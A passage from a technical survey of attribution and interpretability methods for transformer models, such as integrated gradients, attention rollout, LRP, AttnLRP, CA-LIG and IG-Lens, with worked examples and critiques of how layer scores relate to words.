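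Outputs can provide some evidence about hidden steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that need two or three facts, without letting them write out their reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-fact questions correctly, and 60% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. On three-fact questions, the filler raised its accuracy from 18% to 34%. The filler contains no relevant information, so the model probably uses the extra positions for computation. But many different internal computations could produce the same percentages, and telling them apart requires looking at the hidden states.

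### Steps a model writes down

Chat models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which turns some intermediate steps into output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses this text in a method called CAGE. CAGE's graphs connect pieces of text, whereas those of Lindsey and colleagues connect features inside the network.

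Earlier methods score how much each prompt sentence directly affects the answer and ignore the sentences in between. CAGE includes them:

1. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, in the prompt or in the model's own text.
2. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to 1.
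3. It multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one reasoning sentence before the answer. The reasoning depends 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The answer depends 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the reasoning. Direct scores make B look three times as important as A. CAGE gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

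Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and counted how many of the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For one Qwen model, it raised the score of a method that hides one sentence at a time from 0.19 to 0.44. The score is higher when credit is spread evenly, but the model may not have used the sentences evenly. In a more direct test, they removed the top-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons over three datasets, although some of the differences were tiny.

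The drawback of setting negative scores to zero is that a sentence that made the answer less likely gets no score. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative values, but the totals along the paths became unstable.

When the underlying method only hides sentences, CAGE needs only the model's output probabilities. It can recover "the state is Texas" if the model writes that sentence, but not if the model answers "Austin" directly. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the internal computation. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier writes nothing before it gives its label, so CAGE would have no intermediate sentences to connect. It would return the scores of the attribution method it started from, rescaled and without negative values.

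## How do layer-based explanations work?

The simplest layer-based method for explaining a classifier treats one layer's hidden states as the input to the rest of the network and scores them much as SHAP scores tokens.

### Scoring the hidden states of one layer

Integrated gradients works at any layer. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply it to every layer of BERT in four steps:

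1. Run the classifier and save the hidden state $h_t$ at each position $t$ after the chosen layer.
2. Choose a reference state $h'_t$ for each position, such as a vector of zeros.
3. Move all the states from their reference values to their actual values in $m$ equal steps. At each step, run the remaining layers and compute the gradient of the class score.
4. Average the gradients over the steps, multiply by the distance travelled and add up the 768 dimensions.

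The result is one score per position:

$$R_t=\sum_{d=1}^{768}\bigl(h_{t,d}-h'_{t,d}\bigr)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{t,d}}\right|_{h'+\frac km(h-h')}$$

The "not good" example shows the effect of averaging the gradients. Let $n$ and $g$ run from 0 (reference state) to 1 (actual state) at the positions of "not" and "good", and suppose the remaining layers compute $F=-0.5n+2g-3ng$, which reproduces the four class scores from before. When both states have moved a fraction $a$ of the way, the gradient is $2-3a$ for "good" and $-0.5-3a$ for "not". As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the gradient for "good" falls from 2 to −1 and averages +0.5, while the gradient for "not" falls from −0.5 to −3.5 and averages −2.0.

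Integrated gradients also splits the interaction of −3 equally, so its scores are the same as the SHAP scores. Each token's gradient at the start and end of the path equals the change in output when SHAP adds that token first and second, respectively. The methods match this closely only because the interaction is a simple product, but the example shows that access to hidden states doesn't remove the problem of giving each position one score.

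The scores depend on the choice of layer. Suppose the next layer adds the reversal to the hidden state at "good", and later layers use only that position. Scores computed after that layer give "good" the whole −1.5 and "not" zero.

With enough steps, the scores in each layer add up to the class score minus the score at that layer's reference states. If the reference is a vector of zeros at every layer, this total can change from layer to layer, because zeros at different layers can produce different class scores. The total is the same at every layer if the reference states come from running a reference text through the network. Layer conductance, which the Captum library's *Layer Attribution* documents, also keeps the total constant. It gradually changes the input embeddings from the reference to the text and tracks how the hidden states change.

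A score that needs less computation uses only the gradient at the actual text. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, multiply this gradient by the hidden state, sum the products across dimensions and set negative totals to zero. In the "not good" example, with zero vectors as the reference and "negative" as the class to explain, this gives "not" 3.5 and "good" 1. The scores sum to 4.5, three times the class score of 1.5, because the gradient at the actual text counts the words' interaction in full for each word.

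SHAP can also score hidden states. Positions in the set $S$ of the Shapley formula keep their actual states, and the others get reference states. The value $v(S)$ is the class score that the remaining layers compute from these states. A faster version, gradient SHAP, draws a random reference and a random point between it and the actual states. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the actual and reference states, then averages the results over many draws.

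In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) use gradient SHAP and five other methods to score individual units in the last layer of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned to recognise Alzheimer's disease. To relate these scores to the text, they multiply each unit's score by its gradient with respect to a given input dimension, then add the products across all units. The result measures how sensitive the important units are to a word, rather than the word's share of the class score, even if the scores inside the layer were shares of it.

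Applied to hidden states, integrated gradients and SHAP both evaluate the later layers on states that no text would produce. For example, the midpoint between a zero vector and the hidden state at "good" is not the state of a weaker word. Suzuki and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own use of integrated gradients. SHAP has a similar problem when it is applied to tokens, because masking them produces strange texts.

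### Multiplying attention weights

Scores for one layer don't show how information reached that layer. Attention weights alone don't show this either, because after a few layers every hidden state contains information from the whole text. A high weight on the position of "good" in layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that the word "good" mattered.

Attention rollout traces the weights back to the input. In Abnar and Zuidema (2020), *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, the method averages each layer's weights over the heads to get a matrix $W^{(l)}$, in which each row shows where one position looks. It then gives half the weight to attention and half to the residual connection, and multiplies the layers:

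$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,W^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Suppose that in layer 1, "good" puts 60% of its attention on "not" and 40% on itself, while all other positions attend only to themselves. In layer 2, CLS puts 80% on "good" and 20% on itself. After the adjustment for residual connections, "good" contains 30% "not" and 70% "good", and CLS contains 40% "good" and 60% CLS. The final CLS state therefore gets 28% from "good" and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% from "not", even though CLS never attends to "not" directly.

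Rollout gives the same percentages whether one wants to explain "positive" or "negative", and none can be below zero. It also ignores the value vectors that attention mixes and everything the feed-forward blocks do. It assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although one of the two vectors may be much larger than the other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

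Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with the effect of replacing one word at a time with an "unknown" token. In a small transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. For a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, they compared against input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention weights. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but a correlation of 0.13 gives little reason to use rollout to explain sentiment predictions.

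### Dividing the class score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score, so its results do depend on the class. It treats the score as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the numbers that produced it, one layer at a time. If a linear step computes $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$, the relevance $R_j$ of its output goes back to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

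$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and the output has relevance 4. The inputs then get relevance 6 and −2. If the contributions nearly cancel, say 3 and −2.99, these shares would become very large without the small number $\epsilon$, which limits them.

Without biases, the total relevance stays the same at every layer. A bias $b_j$ absorbs part of the relevance, so the scores in a real network don't add up exactly to the class score. Conservation is also a weak test of an explanation, because a rule that gave the entire class score to the first token would pass it. Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output, which SHAP's dummy rule forbids.

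Normalisation is one of two transformer operations that need special rules. It rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so doubling the state hardly changes the result, and a rule based on the gradient passes back almost no relevance. LRP avoids this by treating the scaling factor as a constant.

The other is attention, which multiplies values by weights that also depend on the text. The established version of LRP for transformers treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. A word then gets credit for the information attention takes from its position, but none for its effect on the weights. If "not" reverses "good" by changing the attention weights, this version misses that part of its effect.

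Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, follow the weights as well:

1. When the network multiplies a weight by a value, each factor gets half the relevance.
2. The weight's half goes back through the softmax, the formula that makes the weights sum to 1. If $x_i$ is an attention score before the softmax, $s_i$ the weight after it and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score gets $R_i=x_i(R'_i-s_i\sum_jR'_j)$.
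3. Each attention score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance again splits in half and continues to both positions.

When the reference is zero, Shapley values split a product equally between its two factors, for the same reason that they split the −3 equally between "not" and "good".

The softmax step loses relevance. For example, if two positions have attention scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, step 2 passes on only 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that the softmax gives positive weights even when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The argument is sensible, but the loss means that AttnLRP's token scores need not sum to the class score, even in a network without biases.

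Researchers must still choose how to divide credit within attention. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses adjustable shares for queries, keys and values, and loses completeness at the softmax for the same reason. *Revisiting LRP* argues that LRP methods for transformers overlook the encoding of word positions, which also breaks conservation. In BERT, the vector at each position includes a position vector, so a score for the whole vector may partly reflect the word's position.

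In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether following the attention weights helps. They explained why a model prefers the singular or plural form of a verb, using about 29,000 natural sentences and counting only correct predictions. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

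| Model | LRP with fixed attention weights | AttnLRP | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 28.3% |

AttnLRP did better than LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. On BERT, the size of the gradient, which takes no special rules to compute, identified the subject as often as AttnLRP did. The models may also use cues other than the subject, so the test measures faithfulness only approximately.

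Both versions of LRP are fast. Arras and colleagues show that they need only one forward pass and one backward pass if the software treats certain parts of the computation as constants. For the half-and-half rule, the software writes each product as the sum of two equal halves and treats one half as a constant. This leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient for each factor, so multiplying that gradient by the factor's value gives the factor exactly half of the product's relevance.

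The same backward pass gives every internal unit a relevance score. Achtibat and colleagues applied this to the small language model Phi-1.5, which completes "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". One of the units with high relevance, in layer 17, responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a unit related to sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". SHAP scores for the five words could not have identified either unit. This shows that the units influence the topic, but it doesn't test whether LRP assigned them the right amount of relevance.

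### Links between positions

Suzuki and colleagues use Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (LIG) to measure links between positions before a layer and positions after it. LIG separates the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward block.

Integrated gradients needs a single number to explain, but the output of attention is a vector. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use the distance between that vector and the one computed from the reference states. For the output $u_j$ of one attention head at position $j$, the contribution of position $i$ is

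$$C_{ij}=\sum_d\bigl(z_{i,d}-z'_{i,d}\bigr)\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\lVert u_j(a)-u_j(0)\rVert}{\partial z_{i,d}}\,da$$

where $z_i$ is the hidden state before the layer, $z'_i$ its reference and $a$ the fraction of the path covered. Dividing by the total turns the contributions into shares that sum to 1. A second calculation gives each head's share in the state that leaves the feed-forward block. Multiplying the two shares and adding up the heads gives the link between positions.

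Suppose one head accounts for 70% of the new state at "good" and another for 30%. If "not" contributes 50% to the first head and 10% to the second, its share of that state is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%.

If the method is consistent, these combined shares should match the ones from applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once. Suzuki and colleagues tested this with BERT-base on 1,700 sentences and measured the distance between the two lists of shares. The distance is zero if the lists are identical and 1.41 if each assigns everything to a different position.

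| Reference for the whole layer | Smallest average distance |
|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.769 |
| State of the receiving position | 0.214 |
| State of the receiving position, with its own contribution filled in | 0.784 |

Suzuki and colleagues caution against comparing distances between rows because the scale depends on the reference. The rows still suggest where the mismatch comes from. When the reference is the receiving position's own state, that position doesn't differ from the reference, so its contribution is zero by construction. Agreement is then good, but it becomes poor again when an estimate of that contribution is filled in.

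The likely reason is the residual connection, which copies each state forward. The whole-layer calculation includes this copy, but the feed-forward calculation holds it fixed. LIG's two parts therefore seem consistent for links between different positions, but not for how much of itself each position keeps, which may be the larger share.

Suzuki and colleagues also plot the links for one sentence about a company's falling income. In the first layer, most links connect neighbouring words. Around layer 4, "a decline of 19%" contributes to the distant phrase "The firm's drop in net", and in the last layers the links spread over the whole sentence. This fits the idea that BERT combines nearby words first, but it is one example, from a model that had not been fine-tuned to classify.

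### Combining relevance and attention

Mersha and Kalita's method, CA-LIG, combines several of these ideas. The name stands for Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, but unlike LIG, the method explains a class score. It works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the hidden states of every layer, which gives a list of relevance scores $R^{(b)}$ for each layer $b$.
2. Normalise each list.
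3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, $\nabla A^{(b)}$. This measures how the score would change if one position paid slightly more attention to another.
4. Combine the two, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Bigl[\lambda\,\nabla A^{(b)}\odot\mathrm{Norm}(R^{(b)})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Norm}(R^{(b)})\Bigr]+I$$

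5. Normalise the rows of each matrix and multiply the matrices of all layers, as in rollout.

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each attention gradient by the relevance of the position that receives the attention. The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

Mersha and Kalita use $\lambda=1$ in all their experiments. At this value the second term vanishes, and relevance from integrated gradients only multiplies the attention gradients. If the class score doesn't change when the attention on a word changes, that attention link gets zero, however relevant the word's hidden state is. This is hard to reconcile with their description of $\lambda=1$ as a balanced combination, and of integrated gradients as the primary method and attention gradients as a refinement.

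The multiplication can also make evidence against a class count as evidence for it. Suppose the class is "positive" and the review contains "boring". The relevance of "boring" is negative, and its attention gradient is probably negative too, because more attention to the word would lower the class score. Their product is positive, so the formula would count "boring" in favour of "positive". Negative scores still appear where the two signs differ, but they don't reliably mark words that are evidence against the class.

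The final product in the printed formula also runs from the first layer to the last, the reverse of rollout. In the rollout example, that order would give "not" a share of zero in the final CLS state instead of 12%. This may only be a typo in the formula, and the software may well multiply in the right order.

The scores are no longer complete after these steps. Integrated gradients produces scores that sum to a difference in the class score, but normalisation removes their original scale. Mersha and Kalita describe this normalisation once as symmetric min-max scaling and once as L1 normalisation, which divides by the sum of the absolute values. Under L1 normalisation, a layer with scores of 4 and −1 and a layer with scores of 0.4 and −0.1 both end up with 0.8 and −0.2. The attention gradients, the added identity matrix and the second normalisation then change the totals again.

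If each row of the final matrix sums to 1, as in rollout, that total comes from the last normalisation and gives no information about the class score. Mersha and Kalita list "approximate conservation" for CA-LIG in their comparison of methods, but elsewhere call its maps relevance-conserving. CA-LIG's scores are best read as a ranking of words. In a test that did not include SHAP, they matched human-marked words better than scores from rollout, LRP and ordinary integrated gradients did.

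### What a layer profile shows

Mersha and Kalita also plot CA-LIG's relevance layer by layer for one sentence, "This movie was absolutely amazing", in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on film reviews. Relevance is low in the early layers, with a small peak at layer 4. It rises to a second peak at layer 8, dips at layer 10 and is highest at layer 12. Attention to the CLS token stays roughly level. They interpret the three stages as surface features, contextual reasoning and the final decision, in line with earlier studies of BERT.

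One five-word sentence can't establish processing stages for BERT in general. "This movie was absolutely amazing" contains no negation, contrast or long-distance dependency, so it is an especially poor test of contextual reasoning.

A more basic difficulty is that a hidden state can be important in a layer that doesn't change it. In the network with three working layers followed by nine idle ones, the prediction is complete after layer 3. Every idle layer passes on the same states, so integrated gradients with the same reference gives them the same high scores in layers 3 to 12. A high score at layer 8 therefore shows that the states there carry something the class score depends on, but not that layer 8 computed it.

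The height of the curve also depends on the normalisation. If each layer's absolute scores add up to 1, every layer has the same total, so the totals can't be used to compare the layers' importance. Any differences in height must then come from other steps, such as the attention gradients.

The second curve in their plot, which is somewhat easier to interpret, shows the result of applying the output layer to the hidden states after each layer. It also peaks at layer 12, but a peak there is expected in any case because fine-tuning adjusts the output layer to the states of layer 12. To find out whether layer 8 matters for negation, one could skip the layer, or replace its output with its output for a similar sentence, and see which predictions change.

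### When the prediction becomes readable

Applying a network's output layer to earlier hidden states is known as the logit lens. For language models, it turns the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$ into a probability for a chosen word:

$$f(h_l)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{head}(\mathrm{norm}(h_l))\bigr)_{\text{word}}$$

Here "norm" is the final normalisation and "head" the output layer, which computes a logit for every word in the vocabulary. A related method, the tuned lens, first trains a small correction for each layer, because earlier layers may store the same information in a different form.

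The logit lens gives the level of the probability at each depth. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, wants to know how much each layer adds. IG-Lens draws a path from a reference state through the hidden states of the chosen layers to the last one, and applies integrated gradients to each segment. The contribution of a layer is the integral over the segment that ends there:

$$G_l=\int_0^1\nabla f\bigl(h_{l-1}+a(h_l-h_{l-1})\bigr)\cdot(h_l-h_{l-1})\,da=f(h_l)-f(h_{l-1})$$

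The second equality holds because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Summing over the layers adds and subtracts each intermediate value once, leaving only the final probability minus the probability at the reference state.

IG-Lens doesn't compute the gradients in its default setting. It divides each segment into small steps and adds up the observed changes in probability. With three steps, the sum is

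$$(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+(f_3-f_2)=f_3-f_0$$

The result is the same for any number of steps, including one. For neighbouring layers, the default result is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, which anyone with a logit-lens curve can get by subtraction. Such differences add up exactly to the total change in any sequence of numbers, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the readings are meaningful. Nguyen concedes that the underlying identity is elementary.

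Nguyen's example is a small 16-layer Llama model that answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi".

| Segment | Change in probability of "capital" | Change in probability of "anoi" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference state to layer 12 | +0.959 | +0.025 |
| Layer 12 to 13 | +0.033 | +0.015 |
| Layer 13 to 14 | −0.081 | +0.180 |
| Layer 14 to 15 | +0.080 | +0.190 |
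| Layer 15 to 16 | +0.009 | +0.59 |
| **Total** | **1.000** | **1.000** |

"Capital" is readable much earlier than "anoi", which is plausible because the question already contains the word. But the +0.959 that IG-Lens assigns to layer 12 covers all layers up to 12, because that was the first layer Nguyen chose. The prediction may have become readable at layer 5 or layer 11.

The choice of scale also affects which layer seems decisive. A rise in probability from 0.40 to 0.60 is five times as large as one from 0.95 to 0.99. In log odds, the second change is larger, at 1.65 compared with 0.81. Differences in log odds also sum exactly, and for a classifier they have the advantage of being on the same scale as most SHAP scores.

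A larger limitation is that $f$ contains no attention or feed-forward block, so it measures what the output layer can read from a state immediately and leaves out what later layers would do with it. Suppose layer 6 of BERT computes that "not good" is negative and stores this at the position of "good", and layer 11 moves it to CLS. The readings at CLS don't change until layer 11, so the explanation attributes the whole effect to that layer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* raises the same objection to direct readings in general, since early layers act mostly through later ones.

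Nguyen accepts this omission to get an exact sum. Changing a hidden state and rerunning all later layers would include these indirect routes, but the resulting effects don't generally add up to the final probability. Nguyen proposes a test in which removing the layer where a prediction becomes readable should lower its probability more than removing other layers does. IG-Lens has not yet been tested this way, and the layer-6 example suggests it could fail, because removing layer 6 would lower the probability as much as removing layer 11.

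IG-Lens correctly gives idle layers a contribution of zero, because the reading doesn't change across them. Integrated gradients gives their states the same scores as before. This is also correct, because integrated gradients measures how much the class score depends on a layer's states, while IG-Lens measures what the layer adds to the reading.

### What each method needs and returns

The compute requirements below are for one text and a twelve-layer BERT model. A gradient pass is one forward pass followed by one backward pass.

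| Method | What it observes | What it returns | What the scores sum to | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at a layer | Hidden states and gradients | One score per position in that layer | Class score minus the score at the layer's reference states | About 50 gradient passes per layer |
| SHAP at a layer | Hidden states and class scores, with gradients in the fast version | One score per hidden state or unit | The same difference, approximately in the fast version | One run or gradient pass per sample |
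| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One share per input token for each position | 1 for each position | One run |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | Hidden states and weights | Scores for tokens and all internal units | Class score, minus what biases absorb | One gradient pass |
| AttnLRP | Hidden states and weights, including queries and keys | Scores for tokens and all internal units | Class score, minus what biases and the softmax absorb | One gradient pass |
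| LIG | Hidden states and gradients within a layer | Links between positions, separately for attention and feed-forward blocks | 1 for each receiving position | About 32 gradient steps for each receiving position, repeated for heads and layers |
| CA-LIG | Hidden states, gradients and attention gradients | A map of links between tokens, and a profile across layers | Nothing tied to the class score | About 600 gradient passes |
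| Logit lens | Hidden states and the output layer | One probability per layer | Nothing | One run, plus the output layer at each depth |
| IG-Lens | Hidden states and the output layer | One change in probability per chosen layer | Final probability minus the probability at the reference state | The same as the logit lens, if it takes one step per segment |

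## Can scores from different layers be added, and do they still refer to words?

Integrated gradients scores have the same total in every layer, as long as each layer's reference states come from running the same reference text. Each layer's scores therefore account for the whole prediction, and adding scores across layers counts it more than once.

Suppose a classifier scores "truly good" 3.0 higher than a masked version, and we explain this difference at two layers. After layer 12, CLS receives the full 3.0 because the output layer uses no other position.

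| Position | Score after layer 6 | Score after layer 12 | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| CLS | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The sum is 6.0, twice the actual change. With all twelve layers it would be 36.0.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, prove the underlying result for layer conductance. The credit that enters at input number $x_i$ and passes through hidden number $y_j$ is

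$$C_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The product inside the integral, summed over all hidden units in a layer, equals $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the gradient at the input, by the chain rule. The layer's scores therefore add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the same total as integrated gradients at the input. This holds for any layer whose hidden states contain everything that later layers receive. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that a hidden unit's total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path that the hidden states follow.

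LRP also keeps the total the same in every layer, apart from what biases absorb, so adding its scores across layers has the same effect.

Averaging brings the total back to 3.0, but the individual scores remain hard to interpret. In the example, CLS gets 2.0 of the 3.0, although its input embedding is the same for every review. The average also depends on how many layers hold the information in each form. In the network with three working layers followed by nine idle ones, CLS gets all the credit in ten of the twelve layers. If the idle layers come first, it gets none in nine of the twelve, assuming the reference text keeps the CLS token. The averages would therefore differ greatly, even though the two networks have identical outputs.

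### Sums that count each change once

Scores from different layers can be added if each score covers only what changed since the previous layer, as in IG-Lens. Nguyen objects that conductance scores from different layers don't sum to the total change in the prediction. This is true, but only because the scores within each layer already sum to that total.

ALTI-Logit, a method that Arras and colleagues compare with LRP, divides the prediction among layers in another way. It relies on the residual connections, which make the final hidden state a sum of everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. Each block's addition counts once. The method then traces the attention blocks' shares back to the input tokens and leaves the feed-forward blocks' shares undivided:

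$$\sum_t R_t+\sum_l M_l=\text{logit}$$

Here $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $M_l$ is the part of the logit attributed to the feed-forward block in layer $l$. If the logit is 3.0 and the feed-forward blocks account for 1.2 of it, the token scores sum to 1.8, and the remaining 1.2 is assigned to layers rather than words. Arras and colleagues did not adapt the method to BERT. Doing so would require a substantial redesign because BERT normalises after each addition.

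Researchers can also remove a layer and measure how much worse the model gets, but these effects don't generally add up either. *Accordion* (2026) tests a language model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second run of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by 8.07. For four groups of adjacent layers, the joint effect was 15% to 33% of the sum of the individual effects, but for layers spaced four apart it was 96% to 103%. At least in this model, the effect of removing a layer's second run depends heavily on whether its neighbours still run twice.

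### What a position in a deep layer stands for

Heat maps of layer scores usually put the original words along one axis. A label such as "good" is accurate at the embedding layer, but in later layers the vector at that position also contains information from other words that attention has brought in.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied how much of the original word remains in BERT's hidden states. They ran 408 short texts through a model that had not been fine-tuned, then trained a linear map to turn each hidden state back into its input embedding. Even after layer 12, the map's output was closer to the right word's embedding than to any other in the same text 93% of the time. Without the trained map, the match was good up to layer 4 and then steadily worsened.

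A second measurement, by Brunner and colleagues, gives a different impression. They calculated how sensitive each hidden state is to small changes in each input embedding and converted the sensitivities into shares of the total.

| Layer | Median share of the word at that position | States on which another word has more influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

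The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1.7%. A word still has far more influence on its own position than a typical other word does, but all the other words together have much more. Most of their influence comes from close neighbours, though the share from more distant words grows in later layers.

The two measurements are compatible, because a hidden state can remain recognisable as "good" while the part that decides the class score comes from "not". Being able to recover a word from a state also doesn't show that the state is mainly about that word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds that different prompts lead to different hidden states in models that read from left to right, so in principle one can recover every earlier word from a state, as well as the one at its own position. *Rep2Text* (2025) does this approximately in practice.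 It trains a decoder to reconstruct 16-token passages from a single Llama 3.1 8B hidden state at the last token, and finds the most recoverable information around layers 10 to 15.

Newer work also suggests that context makes up more of each state in later layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates the token's own embedding from what the layers add in GPT-2 Medium. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the contextual part grows from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23. These lengths don't measure either part's effect on a prediction, so they can't be used to divide a relevance score between them.

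*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence for a fine-tuned classifier. The researchers took a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews and looked up which vocabulary entry each hidden state most resembled. In one review, the hidden state at "ashamed" was closest to "ashamed" up to layer 9 and to the separator token from layer 10 on. After layer 12, the hidden states across a long stretch of the review were closest to "scenery", a word that doesn't occur in the review.

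The information about "ashamed" may still be there, because Conti and colleagues compared late hidden states directly with input embeddings. Brunner and colleagues' untrained lookup also got worse with depth, while their trained map still worked. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of coordinates matters. In a model built like the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between what components write and what later components read was −0.02 when the two were in different coordinates and 0.28 when both were in those of the reading component's layer.

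Conti and colleagues conclude that explanations should rely on early layers, which preserve the words better. Scores for early hidden states are easier to attach to words, and they still reflect everything the later layers do with those states. But they add little information beyond scores for the input tokens.

### Tracing credit back to words

A method that traces relevance to the input doesn't have to treat the hidden state at "good" as the word "good". In conductance, for example, $C_{ij}$ records both where the credit enters and which hidden state it passes through. The scores after layer 6 in the earlier example might break down as follows.

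| Credit that enters at | Through position "truly" | Through position "good" | Through CLS | Total for the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| **Total for the position** | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The position "good" has a score of 1.8, a third of which comes from the word "truly". The word "good" has a score of 2.0, of which 0.8 has already moved to CLS. The row totals stay the same in every layer, but the column totals change as attention moves information between positions. A heat map that shows only column totals and labels them with words can lead readers to mistake a position's score for a word's score.

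*DePass* (2025) works forward through the model, splitting each hidden state into one vector per input token and carrying these vectors through the layers separately. It then applies the output weights to each vector, which gives every input token a share of the logit. LRP and AttnLRP work backwards from the class score to the input tokens. Mixing is an objection to reading their scores for an intermediate layer as if they described words, but not to their final scores, which are assigned to the input tokens.

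These methods still have to split the credit when words act together, so their final scores have the same limits as any other list of one score per token.

### The choice of reference state

Scores for hidden states, like token scores, depend on the reference. Suppose the hidden state at "good" contributes 2.0 to the class score and the later layers add up such contributions. If the reference state contributes nothing, the score for "good" is 2.0. If the reference is an average state from enthusiastic reviews that contributes 2.5, the score is −0.5, and the word looks like criticism instead of praise.

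Choosing a neutral reference is harder for hidden states than for tokens because few people have an intuition about what a neutral vector would be. The zero vector is simple but may not resemble any state the network produces. The network can produce the hidden states of a masked text, but using them brings in the problems of masking.

In their consistency test of LIG, Suzuki and colleagues found that the choice of reference matters much less for the feed-forward part than for attention. Switching the feed-forward reference from zero to the output that attention produces at its own reference changed the distance between LIG's combined shares and the whole-layer shares by at most about 0.001. When the whole-layer calculation used the receiving position's state as its reference, the best distance was 0.214, with attention using the same reference. That distance rose to 0.239 when they filled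 in an estimate of the position's own contribution to attention.

Switching the attention reference to zero changed the distance by only 0.007 or 0.008 with the other two whole-layer references. These effects are also small, but Suzuki and colleagues report only the three best combinations in each group, so poor choices could have a larger effect. The test measures LIG's internal consistency, so a reference that makes the parts match the whole could still be a bad one for explaining a classifier's decision.

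### When the order of multiplication changes the scores

AttnLRP needs no reference vector, but its rules also involve choices. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that its rule for multiplication violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with the same outputs get the same attributions. The rule gives each factor of a product half the relevance. When 2, 3 and 4 are multiplied, their attributions therefore depend on which two are multiplied first, although the product is always 24.

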